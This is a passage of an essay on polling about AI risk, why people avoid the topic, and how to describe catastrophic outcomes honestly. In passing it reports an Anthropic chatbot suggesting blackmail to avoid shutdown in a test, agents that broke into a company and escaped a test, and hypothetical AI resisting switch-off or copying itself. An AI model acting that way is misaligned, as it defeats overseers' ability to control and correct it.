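The lowest and highest figures both come from polls that asked what companies should do. They are 22 percentage points apart, and the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. In Quinnipiac's two cautious options, companies would stop or slow down only until somebody could evaluate the safety of their systems. CBS asked only about speed. A respondent who dislikes an open-ended halt might accept one that ends with a safety check, which would help explain why 30 per cent chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 per cent in the CBS poll. Some people may also have changed their minds in the week between the polls.

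AP-NORC polled people on almost the same days as Quinnipiac, and its figure was 13 points lower. AP-NORC asked what people thought of the pace of AI development, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about it. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still not want American companies to slow down, because Chinese companies might carry on. AP-NORC's figure should therefore have been higher. Since it was lower, Quinnipiac's wording probably raised its total.

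Smaller differences in question wording may matter too. The Economist/YouGov poll asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly" and listed the right pace only among the answers, where 21 per cent chose it. AP-NORC included that option in the question itself, and 27 per cent chose it.

In a Politico poll released on 16 September, 63 per cent of Americans saw a risk, from "moderate" to "certain", that AI could one day destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams. They don't all necessarily expect it to happen. In the same poll, 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent favoured continuing. A CBS poll that same week found only 12 per cent in favour of stopping, but it also offered slowing down as an option, which 43 per cent chose. Politico's poll, as Common Dreams reports it, had no such option, so people who wanted to slow down had to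 choose pausing, continuing or neither.

Because poll results depend on wording, a campaigner who says half of Americans want a pause and an opponent who says one in eight want to stop can both be quoting a real poll. Every wording supports a more modest finding, that most Americans think AI is moving too fast or want companies to slow down.

### Where AI ranks among other worries

None of those questions measured salience, which is how high people rank an issue among their concerns. A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and not think about it again for a year.

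In the autumn of 2026, American voters ranked AI low among election issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 per cent called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84 per cent. An October AP-NORC survey, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), found that 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy. In a September poll of 1,502 voters, reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), AI came last of 13 issues. That result is more believable because the poll was commissioned by an organisation that had reason to hope for a higher ranking. Its founder, Alex Bores, is a former congressional candidate and a target of the AI industry.

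Even these questions overstate how much AI matters to voters, because people could call as many issues important as they liked. Just before the November elections, Reuters/Ipsos asked voters for their top issue. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) lists the top answers as the cost of living (48 per cent), democratic norms (26) and immigration (13). At most 13 per cent chose anything else, including AI.

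There is some evidence on the other side. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports an Emerson poll that placed AI regulation just after immigration and petrol prices. According to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten voters wanted Congress to give new AI laws a high priority, although twice as many said the same of living costs. Data centres can arouse stronger feelings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72 per cent opposed building one in their community. But a person who objects to a data centre's effect on local water supplies and electricity prices may have no view on whether people could lose control of AI.

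The best multi-country evidence comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, and only 31 per cent were confident that it would benefit humanity.

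Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, conclude that most people see AI as one of several changes making life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a problem in itself. If so, a survey that lists issues separately will understate how much people think about AI. A father who worries that his daughter's first job will go to a chatbot may tick "unemployment". Still, few of the respondents who ticked it can have been thinking of extinction.

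### Did the incidents of 2026 change this?

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (July 2025) said that concern about AI was close to becoming mainstream. GZERO Media (2026) reports that in a Public First survey a year later, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Comparing the two surveys can't show that the salience of AI rose, because Public First included countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria and asked about the next five years. Both surveys were too early to capture reactions to the attack on Hugging Face.

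To show that the attack raised salience, a pollster would need to have asked similar people the same question before July and again afterwards. The autumn figures from Pew Research Center and AP-NORC are single readings, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Concern about inflation has been tracked better. *Poll*, Rowland's article for the news service The Center Square, reports that 37 per cent of voters placed inflation among their top three issues in March 2026, 41 per cent in August and 46 per cent in October. Even these figures are not fully comparable, because the pollster lengthened the list of issues from 19 to 21 after the first survey.

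So the incidents did not make AI a leading issue for American voters, but it may have risen from an even lower place.

People also disagree about whether the fear of losing control of AI has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady, with around 60 per cent of people concerned in various polls. Another account of Seismic's findings says that concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. A single survey in June 2025 could not have measured a two-year fall, so the 67 must come from an earlier poll, and the comparison depends on how closely the two polls' questions match.

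Comparing a broad count of worried people from one year with a narrow count from another could easily produce a fall of that size, even if concern hadn't changed. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 31 per cent were extremely concerned, 27 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. Depending on where one draws the line, 85, 58 or 31 per cent of Americans are worried. When YouGov asked Britons whether AI could eventually threaten humanity, 75 per cent were concerned but only 29 per cent were very concerned.

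Trippenbach and colleagues' claim of "around 60 per cent in various polls" also mixes different questions. Neither claim is good evidence of a trend, and both predate the summer of 2026. A journalist could write that majorities in several polls express some concern about losing control, and that nobody has shown whether the share is rising or falling.

### What might make people turn away

Some of this low attention may be avoidance. Researchers have described several ways avoidance can arise, but nearly all of their evidence comes from topics other than AI.

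People sometimes refuse information because of how it would make them feel. *Information Avoidance* (2017), a research review by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, calls a refusal active avoidance only when someone knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Investors, for example, check their accounts less often after the market has fallen. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, never take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. People also avoid information that might oblige them to act. The civil servant who closed the page may have felt frightened as well as powerless, or may have realised that reading on would oblige her to raise the matter with her superiors.

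This research leaves little doubt that some people avoid information. But the investor and the patient turn down a definite answer about themselves, whereas an article on AI risk offers only an uncertain forecast about everyone. That difference could make people more willing to read the article or more likely to put it off.

Other people's calm can also persuade someone that nothing is wrong. In an experiment published in 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had male students fill in questionnaires in a room while smoke came through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who noticed it and went on writing. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student on his own, someone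 would have done so in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). Many of those who stayed said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

The experiment included only ten students beside the assistants and eight groups of three, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. A review by Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) also found that the presence of others inhibits people less when the danger is obvious. And unlike with the smoke, eminent people are loudly raising the alarm about AI. But someone who reads Geoffrey Hinton's warning and finds that nobody at work mentions it may still conclude that it is nothing to worry about.

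Silence also gives people a wrong idea of what others think. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans about major climate policies, such as a carbon tax, and about their concern over climate change. Between 66 and 80 per cent were supportive or concerned, but people guessed on average that only 37 to 43 per cent of Americans were. If people misjudge opinion on AI in the same way, someone who is worried may keep quiet because she thinks she is unusual, which misleads others in turn. The polls in the table can't show whether this happens, because they asked only for people's own opinions. A pollster could find out by also asking people to guess how many Americans think AI is developing too fast, and comparing the average guess with the actual figure.

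Kari Norgaard's *Living in Denial* (2011) describes a Norwegian town's silence about climate change. Norgaard lived there during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001, when the snow came late and the ski area had to make its own. People knew about climate change and talked about the strange weather, but they seldom discussed the cause or what to do about it. Norgaard found unwritten rules behind this. Small talk was supposed to stay light, local politics was supposed to deal with local matters, and teachers felt they had to be hopeful in front of pupils. People could follow these rules without deciding to avoid the subject. Norgaard closely observed only one town, so her study shows how such a silence can work but not how common it is. An office where people talk all day about how to use AI tools, but never about where AI is heading, might be similar.

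### Does the fear of death explain it?

Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on mortality. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people so anxious that they cling to their existing view of the world as a defense. They infer that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them dismiss it. They even suggest that much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it.

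That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. In an experiment by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues (1994), American students who had just written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Richard Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories and did not find the effect, whether or not the theory's originators had advised on the procedure. Armand Chatard and colleagues, who defend the theory, replied that the effect does appear in the laboratories that followed the originators' advice if one excludes those with too few participants. At best, the effect is fragile. It also concerns how people judge an essay about their country, which is different from whether they will read about AI.

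Other facts don't fit the theory well. Jacob Coxon's post that AI could kill everyone reached a huge audience. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with rousing the public. They say it succeeded because many viewers still remembered bombed cities. That explanation is reasonable, but it means familiarity with the danger mattered more than whether the subject was death.

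Their other two explanations for public indifference don't involve avoidance. The first is that people underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up, so forecasts of AI improving itself feel unreal. The second is that people find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Search data are consistent with the second. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots.

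### Three explanations that don't need avoidance

The simplest rival explanation is that people who change the subject don't believe in the danger, and so aren't avoiding it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe from AI unlikely.

Others believe in the danger but have more pressing troubles. Rowland reports that only 13 per cent of American voters placed the national debt and government spending among their top three issues, in a year when the government spent more on interest than on defence. Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion, told him that everybody feels rising prices, but people don't think about the debt in their daily lives. Concern about AI seems similarly remote from daily life. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* found that 55 per cent of participants were highly concerned about its effects on society,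 but only 2.4 per cent were more worried about themselves than about society.

Finally, a person may sensibly judge that she can do very little. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *Terminator*, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Anthony Downs similarly argued in 1957 that it can be rational for a citizen not to spend hours learning about politics, since one vote almost never decides an election.

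How sensible it is to avoid the subject depends on whom the person wants to protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening spent writing to a legislator has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting a law passed, and that the law would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Writing would then cut the writer's own risk of death by 1 in 100 billion, which is too little to justify the effort. Across 8 billion people, it would save 0.08 lives on average, which is a great deal for one evening's work. Theusch would be right that he can do almost nothing for himself, but he could still have a reason to write if he wants to protect other people.

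Researchers could distinguish avoidance from these other explanations by asking people how much they would want to be paid to read each of two texts of equal length, one about AI risk and one about something dull and harmless, such as the history of concrete. They would also ask participants how dangerous they think AI is.

| Explanation | Her estimate of the danger | Price for the AI text | What would make her engage |
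|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Not negligible | Higher than for the dull text | Making the subject easier to bear |
| Disbelief | Negligible | About the same | Better evidence |
| More pressing troubles | Any | About the same | A link to those troubles, or more free time |
| One person can do little | Often high | About the same | An action that would have some effect |

Suppose someone who avoids the subject would read a text about concrete for £2. If she also wants £2 to read one about AI risk, she is only charging for her time. If she wants £6, she would rather give up £4 than know what it says. A sceptic might also charge extra because the subject irritates them, so the researchers would have to check whether the extra charge is larger among people who think the danger is real. Offering people something useful to do would be a poorer test, because it could bring both those who felt powerless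 and those who were frightened back to the subject.

The polls described here didn't let people turn down information, so they can't show how much of the low attention is avoidance. Until someone runs a test that does, it is safer to treat avoidance as one of four possibilities than to assume that anyone who seems uninterested is avoiding the subject.

### Opening the conversation

A friend who wants to talk to the civil servant about AI risk can't offer her £6, but he can find out which explanation applies to her. The steps below are reasonable practice, though almost all the evidence that they work comes from subjects other than AI. Evidence from AI does support some of the facts he would use.

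He should begin by asking something like "Did you see the story about the AI agents that broke into a company? What did you make of it?" rather than summarising the argument that AI could cause extinction. Her answer will show whether she doesn't believe in the risk, is too busy, feels powerless or would rather not know. Surveys about AI suggest he could easily guess her worries wrong. The participants in Travis M.'s study were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. In Seismic's survey, 69 per cent of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

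The evidence that asking makes people more open comes from research on other topics. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) studied canvassers who talked to American voters about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. Conversations in which both sides told stories from their own lives, without judging each other, slightly reduced prejudice for months, while conversations containing only arguments had no detectable effect. But those canvassers were trying to change how voters thought about a group of people, and the same approach may not make people more open to a forecast about machines.

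If she is worried but embarrassed about it, he can tell her that many Americans share her worry. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. He should quote these figures accurately rather than say that "most people think AI will kill us". The idea that hearing them might help is again a guess from climate research. Geiger and Janet Swim (2016) found that people who cared about climate change were less willing to discuss it when they wrongly thought that others didn't share their concern. If she doesn't believe in the danger, the figures give her little reason to change her mind, because the number of people who fear something is poor evidence that it will happen.

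He should also give her time. No study of AI tests this directly, but weeks of discussion barely moved the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, so one lunch is unlikely to change her mind. Doctors have more practice with unwelcome news, and Walter Baile and colleagues (2000) published a protocol, SPIKES, for telling patients that they have cancer. The doctor asks what the patient already understands and how much she wants to know, then gives the information in small pieces, checking after each that she has followed it. This advice comes mainly from clinical experience. A friend raising AI risk also has far less reason to insist on being heard than a doctor with a diagnosis.

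Then he can suggest something to do. Medical research gives some support for this, because people are more willing to learn whether they have a disease if doctors can treat it. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe add a little evidence about AI. People in them cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. They may need a reason to think the problem is partly a public one more than they need further worry.

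The suggested action has to address the danger being discussed. A family can agree on a code word tonight so that a scammer with a copy of their daughter's voice can't pass for her, but that does nothing about loss of control. Someone who wants to influence the larger risk could answer a public consultation or ask a candidate whether they support outside testing. The civil servant could find out which AI agents her own department uses and who can switch them off. Her friend should admit that each of these will probably have a small effect. If he promises more and she finds out he exaggerated, she will have more reason to think the subject is not worth her time.

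If she says she would rather not talk about it, he should stop. Golman and colleagues point out that avoiding information can be reasonable, for instance when the information would cause distress and change nothing, and he may not know that she is ill or looking after somebody who is. Respecting her refusal may also help his cause. Christopher Carpenter (2013) combined 42 studies and found that people agreed to requests more often when the person asking told them they were free to refuse. Many of those requests were for small things such as bus fare, so this evidence too comes from a different setting. It would be a mistake to tell her she is free to refuse and then keep pressing. He can say that he is happy to talk another time, and leave it to her to bring the subject up.

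## Describing catastrophic outcomes without alarmism

Suppose the civil servant raises the subject again and asks her friend what he is so afraid of. If he tells her that AI could kill everyone she loves, she may want to do something about it, or she may turn away from the subject again. He may also be claiming more than he knows. Psychologists have studied how people react to frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, but he can learn more about how much to claim from how earlier warnings turned out.

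### What fear does to an audience

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known theory of frightening messages, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges whether the threat is serious and could affect her. If not, she ignores it. Otherwise she considers efficacy, meaning whether anything would reduce the danger and whether she could do it herself. When efficacy seems high, she acts to reduce the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. When it seems low, she tries to reduce her fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists the usual ways people do this, including avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing the threat down. On this theory, a warning about extinction is close to the worst case, because the threat is as large as possible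 and one listener can do very little about it.

The evidence supports part of Witte's theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. People who saw the more frightening message moved towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with people who didn't. This means that a random person who saw it would be more persuaded than a random person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time. The effect was about twice as large when the message also assured people that they could act or that acting would help (0.43, compared with 0.21 without that assurance), as the theory predicts. But messages without the assurance still worked a little, and the analysis found no type of fear appeal that backfired on average.

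They also found no gain from making a moderately frightening message more frightening. That result comes from only 21 samples, and a modest effect in either direction would fit the data. Mentioning death did not change a message's effect in the ways terror management theory predicts, which is another reason to doubt that people are incapable of hearing about extinction.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which Kok and colleagues hold that they succeed only in rare cases. One difficulty is that researchers often measure what people think or intend instead of what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found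 that the frightening message made no difference.

The absence of backfire in the meta-analysis is weaker reassurance for a campaigner on AI than for a doctor. About four in five of the samples concerned health, where people usually know of something they can do. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung with no advice attached already knows that she could stop smoking, so the lack of an efficacy statement in these studies doesn't mean that people felt helpless. Somebody who hears that AI may kill everyone has no such step in mind.

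### The doom message in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison, since one person can do little about that either. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises, including a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the eleven or a passage from a literary text. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

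The doom message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than anything else in the experiment, but it also lowered the number of trees people planted. It reduced support for climate policy among participants who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find this kind of backfire.

Part of the fall in tree planting may be due to people losing patience with the survey rather than to fear, since the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other exercises increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. They suggest helplessness as one possible explanation but did not test it.

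A campaign that measured success by shares would have rated the doom message highly, even though it did worse than the literary passage on the only task that took effort. The experiment also weakens advice from the previous section. Correcting people's mistaken impression of how many others care about the climate did not change their beliefs or the policies they supported, so telling the civil servant that many Americans share her worry may achieve less than her friend hopes.

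### Which messages about AI people find compelling

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Fifteen times, each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest and children did nearly as well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

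This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them compelling. For the same reason, some theme has to come last, even if every message would persuade people who saw it by itself. The test was meant to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody was asked to sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's score. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. One or two badly written messages about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

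The messages about weapons of mass destruction also describe catastrophe, yet they scored better than the ones on existential risk. Perhaps people object more to being unable to picture a disaster than to its size. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher who runs Palisade Research, told an audience of content creators that he says "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars and airports, and that they usually ask to hear more. This is only an anecdote, but those strangers could ask him how it would happen, unlike respondents choosing among four slogans.

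Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they wanted to know how to mobilise people. They plan to use worries about jobs and children to win support for measures such as independent audits and testing before release, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A campaigner can follow that plan honestly by giving both these worries and the risk of catastrophe as reasons. If she talks only about children because messages about extinction test badly, supporters who later learn her main reason may feel used.

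The ranking may also be out of date. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and eleven months before Jacob Coxon's resignation. If extinction did badly as a message because people had nothing to picture, an account of agents breaking into a real company might do better. Or it might make people worry more about hackers but not about extinction. Repeating the test with the original 18 messages and a few about the attack would distinguish these possibilities, and would take about two days with an online panel.

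A story about one person can make a risk easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after those with a single victim. The researchers attributed the difference to vividness, although the caption of their chart reverses the ratings. Everyone in the study read a story about harm, so part of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers expected. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one not taken from a news report.

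### Persuading people and informing them

These studies all measured whether people became more worried, more willing to act or more impressed, but none measured whether their beliefs became more accurate.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. Then he found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The new word had some basis in the paper, but a person who saw only the title would not learn that the events took place in an invented test scenario and that nobody died.

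A message informs people if it brings their beliefs closer to the evidence, whether they started too low or too high. In the survey of December 2024, 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparable. Learning this should raise the estimate of someone who had guessed that 5 per cent of researchers thought so, and lower the estimate of someone who had guessed 95 per cent. A gripping story about a nerve agent would probably raise both estimates. Researchers could easily check for this in a message test by asking people to estimate a known figure before and after they see the message.

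Vivid stories can still inform people. The attack on Hugging Face shows how agents can get out of a test and cooperate in ways their developer did not authorise, which is hard to convey with a percentage. But it provides almost no evidence about how likely extinction is, so a speaker who uses an incident to explain how a harm could come about has to give the probability separately.

### What a false alarm costs

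Alarmism also includes warning too often. On average, 75 per cent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect*. People might stop taking shelter when most warnings turn out to be false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, they expected between 12 and 29 per cent more deaths and between 14 and 32 per cent more injuries from an otherwise similar tornado. They could not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the data don't record. *Cry Wolf Effect*, which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, concluded that the fear of a complacent public may be overblown, but it relied on what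 people said about warnings rather than on casualty records.

Warning less often can also do harm. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters who raised their threshold for warning issued fewer false alarms but were more likely to miss tornadoes and to leave people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice do about equal harm, so the weather service could not save lives just by changing its threshold and had to improve its forecasts.

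With AI there are far fewer warnings to learn from, and people can easily conclude too much from a run of years without disaster. A hypothetical forecaster warns of ten unrelated dangers, giving each a 10 per cent chance, and none occurs. Critics call her an alarmist, but if her figures were right, there was a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none would occur.

Ten occasions without the event are still some evidence against the forecaster. If her critics put the chance at 1 per cent each time, the probability of this result is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, on their estimate, compared with 35 per cent on hers. Someone who began by giving the forecaster and her critics even odds should now believe her with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90), or 28 per cent.

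| What happens after ten warnings | Chance if she is right (10% each) | Chance if critics are right (1% each) | Belief in the forecaster, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None comes true | 35% | 90% | 28% |
| Exactly one comes true | 39% | 9% | 81% |

A fall from 50 to 28 per cent is a reason to trust her less, but not to ignore her, and a single success would more than reverse it. If she had said 90 per cent each time, the chance of ten failures would have been one in 10 billion, and the critics would be right to stop listening.

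Warnings about AI are also rarely independent. If all ten warnings depended on one assumption, such as agents becoming reliable by 2025, they might all fail together. In the extreme case they would count as a single warning, and belief in the forecaster would fall only to 48 per cent. A list of ten failed AI predictions that share one mistaken assumption is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent failures.

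Nobody could confirm a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would survive to do so. To earn trust, a forecaster who warns of extinction has to make smaller predictions that people can check along the way.

### Two warnings about nuclear war

In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". He, Richard Turco and three other scientists published the study behind this claim in *Science* that December. Burning cities would fill the air with soot. If the soot rose above the clouds, rain could not wash it out, and for months it would block enough sunlight to freeze the continents and ruin harvests far from any explosion. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which store heat. It predicted inland temperatures of −15 to −25 °C.

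Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model with an ocean and found much milder cooling than the first nuclear winter estimates of 1983. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", though they still expected serious damage to the climate. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and again found that a large nuclear war would cause catastrophic cooling lasting for years. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would burn and how high it would rise. It was overconfident to treat the first figures as settled in 1983, or to decide in 1986 that there was nothing left to fear.

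In January 1991, as Iraq threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke could harm harvests in South Asia. He compared its likely effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused a "year without a summer". Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight. Around the Gulf it was dark at noon and temperatures fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia's harvests were spared. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

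The failure of Sagan's forecast was evidence about only one step in the nuclear winter argument, whether smoke rises high enough to stay up, and it came from oil wells, which burn differently from cities. Opponents nevertheless took it as a refutation of nuclear winter. If Sagan had put a probability on that step and told his audience that everything else depended on it, they could have seen more easily what had failed. His forecast did have the great merit that anyone could check it within a year.

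Sagan also appeared on the panel discussion that followed *The Day After*, the television film that Trippenbach and colleagues credit with rousing the public. About 100 million Americans watched its nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri on 20 November 1983. Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found little sign of such an effect. William Adams and colleagues (1984) found no major change in Americans' views on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) also found only limited effects on what viewers wanted done. The reputation of these results was such that two researchers called their 1986 reassessment *Half a nation saw nuclear war and nobody blinked?*

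The film may still have got people talking, and surveys taken within weeks could miss slower changes. Many Americans already feared nuclear war and supported a freeze on new weapons, so the film had fewer minds to change. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. A campaigner for disarmament could have watched the same scenes and drawn the opposite lesson about deterrence, because the film showed how terrible a war would be, not which policy would prevent one.

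### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often fear that people will stop believing them if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also got a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

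Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was too small to distinguish from chance. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the people who wrote the report, but this result did not recur in the second experiment. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

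Readers interpret numerical ranges somewhat differently, which averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reviews earlier studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These experiments used modest ranges for facts about the present, such as about 5 per cent either side of the estimate for unemployment. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI gave estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent, and nobody has shown that people would react as calmly to a range that wide. Still, the findings support giving the range rather than a phrase such as "some experts are concerned", which shows that the speaker is unsure but not how unsure.

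### A checklist for claims about catastrophe

The cases above suggest six things to state when describing a very bad outcome.

| State | Question to answer | Example of what goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | What steps lead from today to the disaster? | Listeners fill the gap with a film they have seen |
| The probability | How likely is it, and who says so? | A 10 per cent warning sounds like a failed prophecy ten years later |
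| The conditions | What has to be true first? | Critics treat smoke from oil wells as a test of the whole theory |
| The date | By when? | Nobody can ever check the claim |
| What would show it wrong | What could people observe before the disaster? | The speaker can explain away any result |
| What can be done | Who could reduce the danger, and how? | Frightened people share the message and do nothing else |

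An alarmist sentence might be: "AI will kill us all by the end of the decade." It gives a date, and nothing else on the list. A version that passes would be longer:

"Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, though other experts put it far lower. The fear is that developers will build a system much more capable than people, its training will give it unintended goals, and it will stop anyone from switching it off. This could happen only if developers build such a system before they can check its goals. If outside testers could reliably find hidden goals, even in the newest models, there would be much less to fear. Governments could require that testing before release."

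A dismissive sentence needs the same treatment. "Killer robots are science fiction, and the experts have been crying wolf for years" contains no probability at all, and treats a few quiet years as proof. The sceptic could write:

"I think the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 1,000, close to what a group of sceptical forecasters estimated in 2023. People decide what AI systems can access, and I expect companies to find and fix dangerous faults while the damage is still small. I would change my mind if agents kept breaking out of tests after companies had tightened security, or if one copied itself to avoid deletion. Companies should have to report such incidents."

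The two versions still differ by a factor of about a hundred, and they cover different periods. But each author has named evidence that would count against their own version, and both support measures that would help reveal it.

A headline can't fit all of this. If there is room for only two items, they should usually be the probability and the timeframe, attributed to their source, as in "AI has over 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, Anthropic researcher says". The other details can go in the article.

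Some published advice leaves out parts of the checklist. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, avoiding jargon and hyperbole, pointing to real incidents, admitting uncertainty, listening first and offering some hope. Most of this agrees with the research above, especially the suggestion that people can write to their representatives, which gives a frightened listener something to do. But the page sums up the danger as "a good chance" that people won't be able to control AIs that experts expect "soon", and one listener could take "a good chance" to mean 10 per cent while another takes it to mean 70 per cent.

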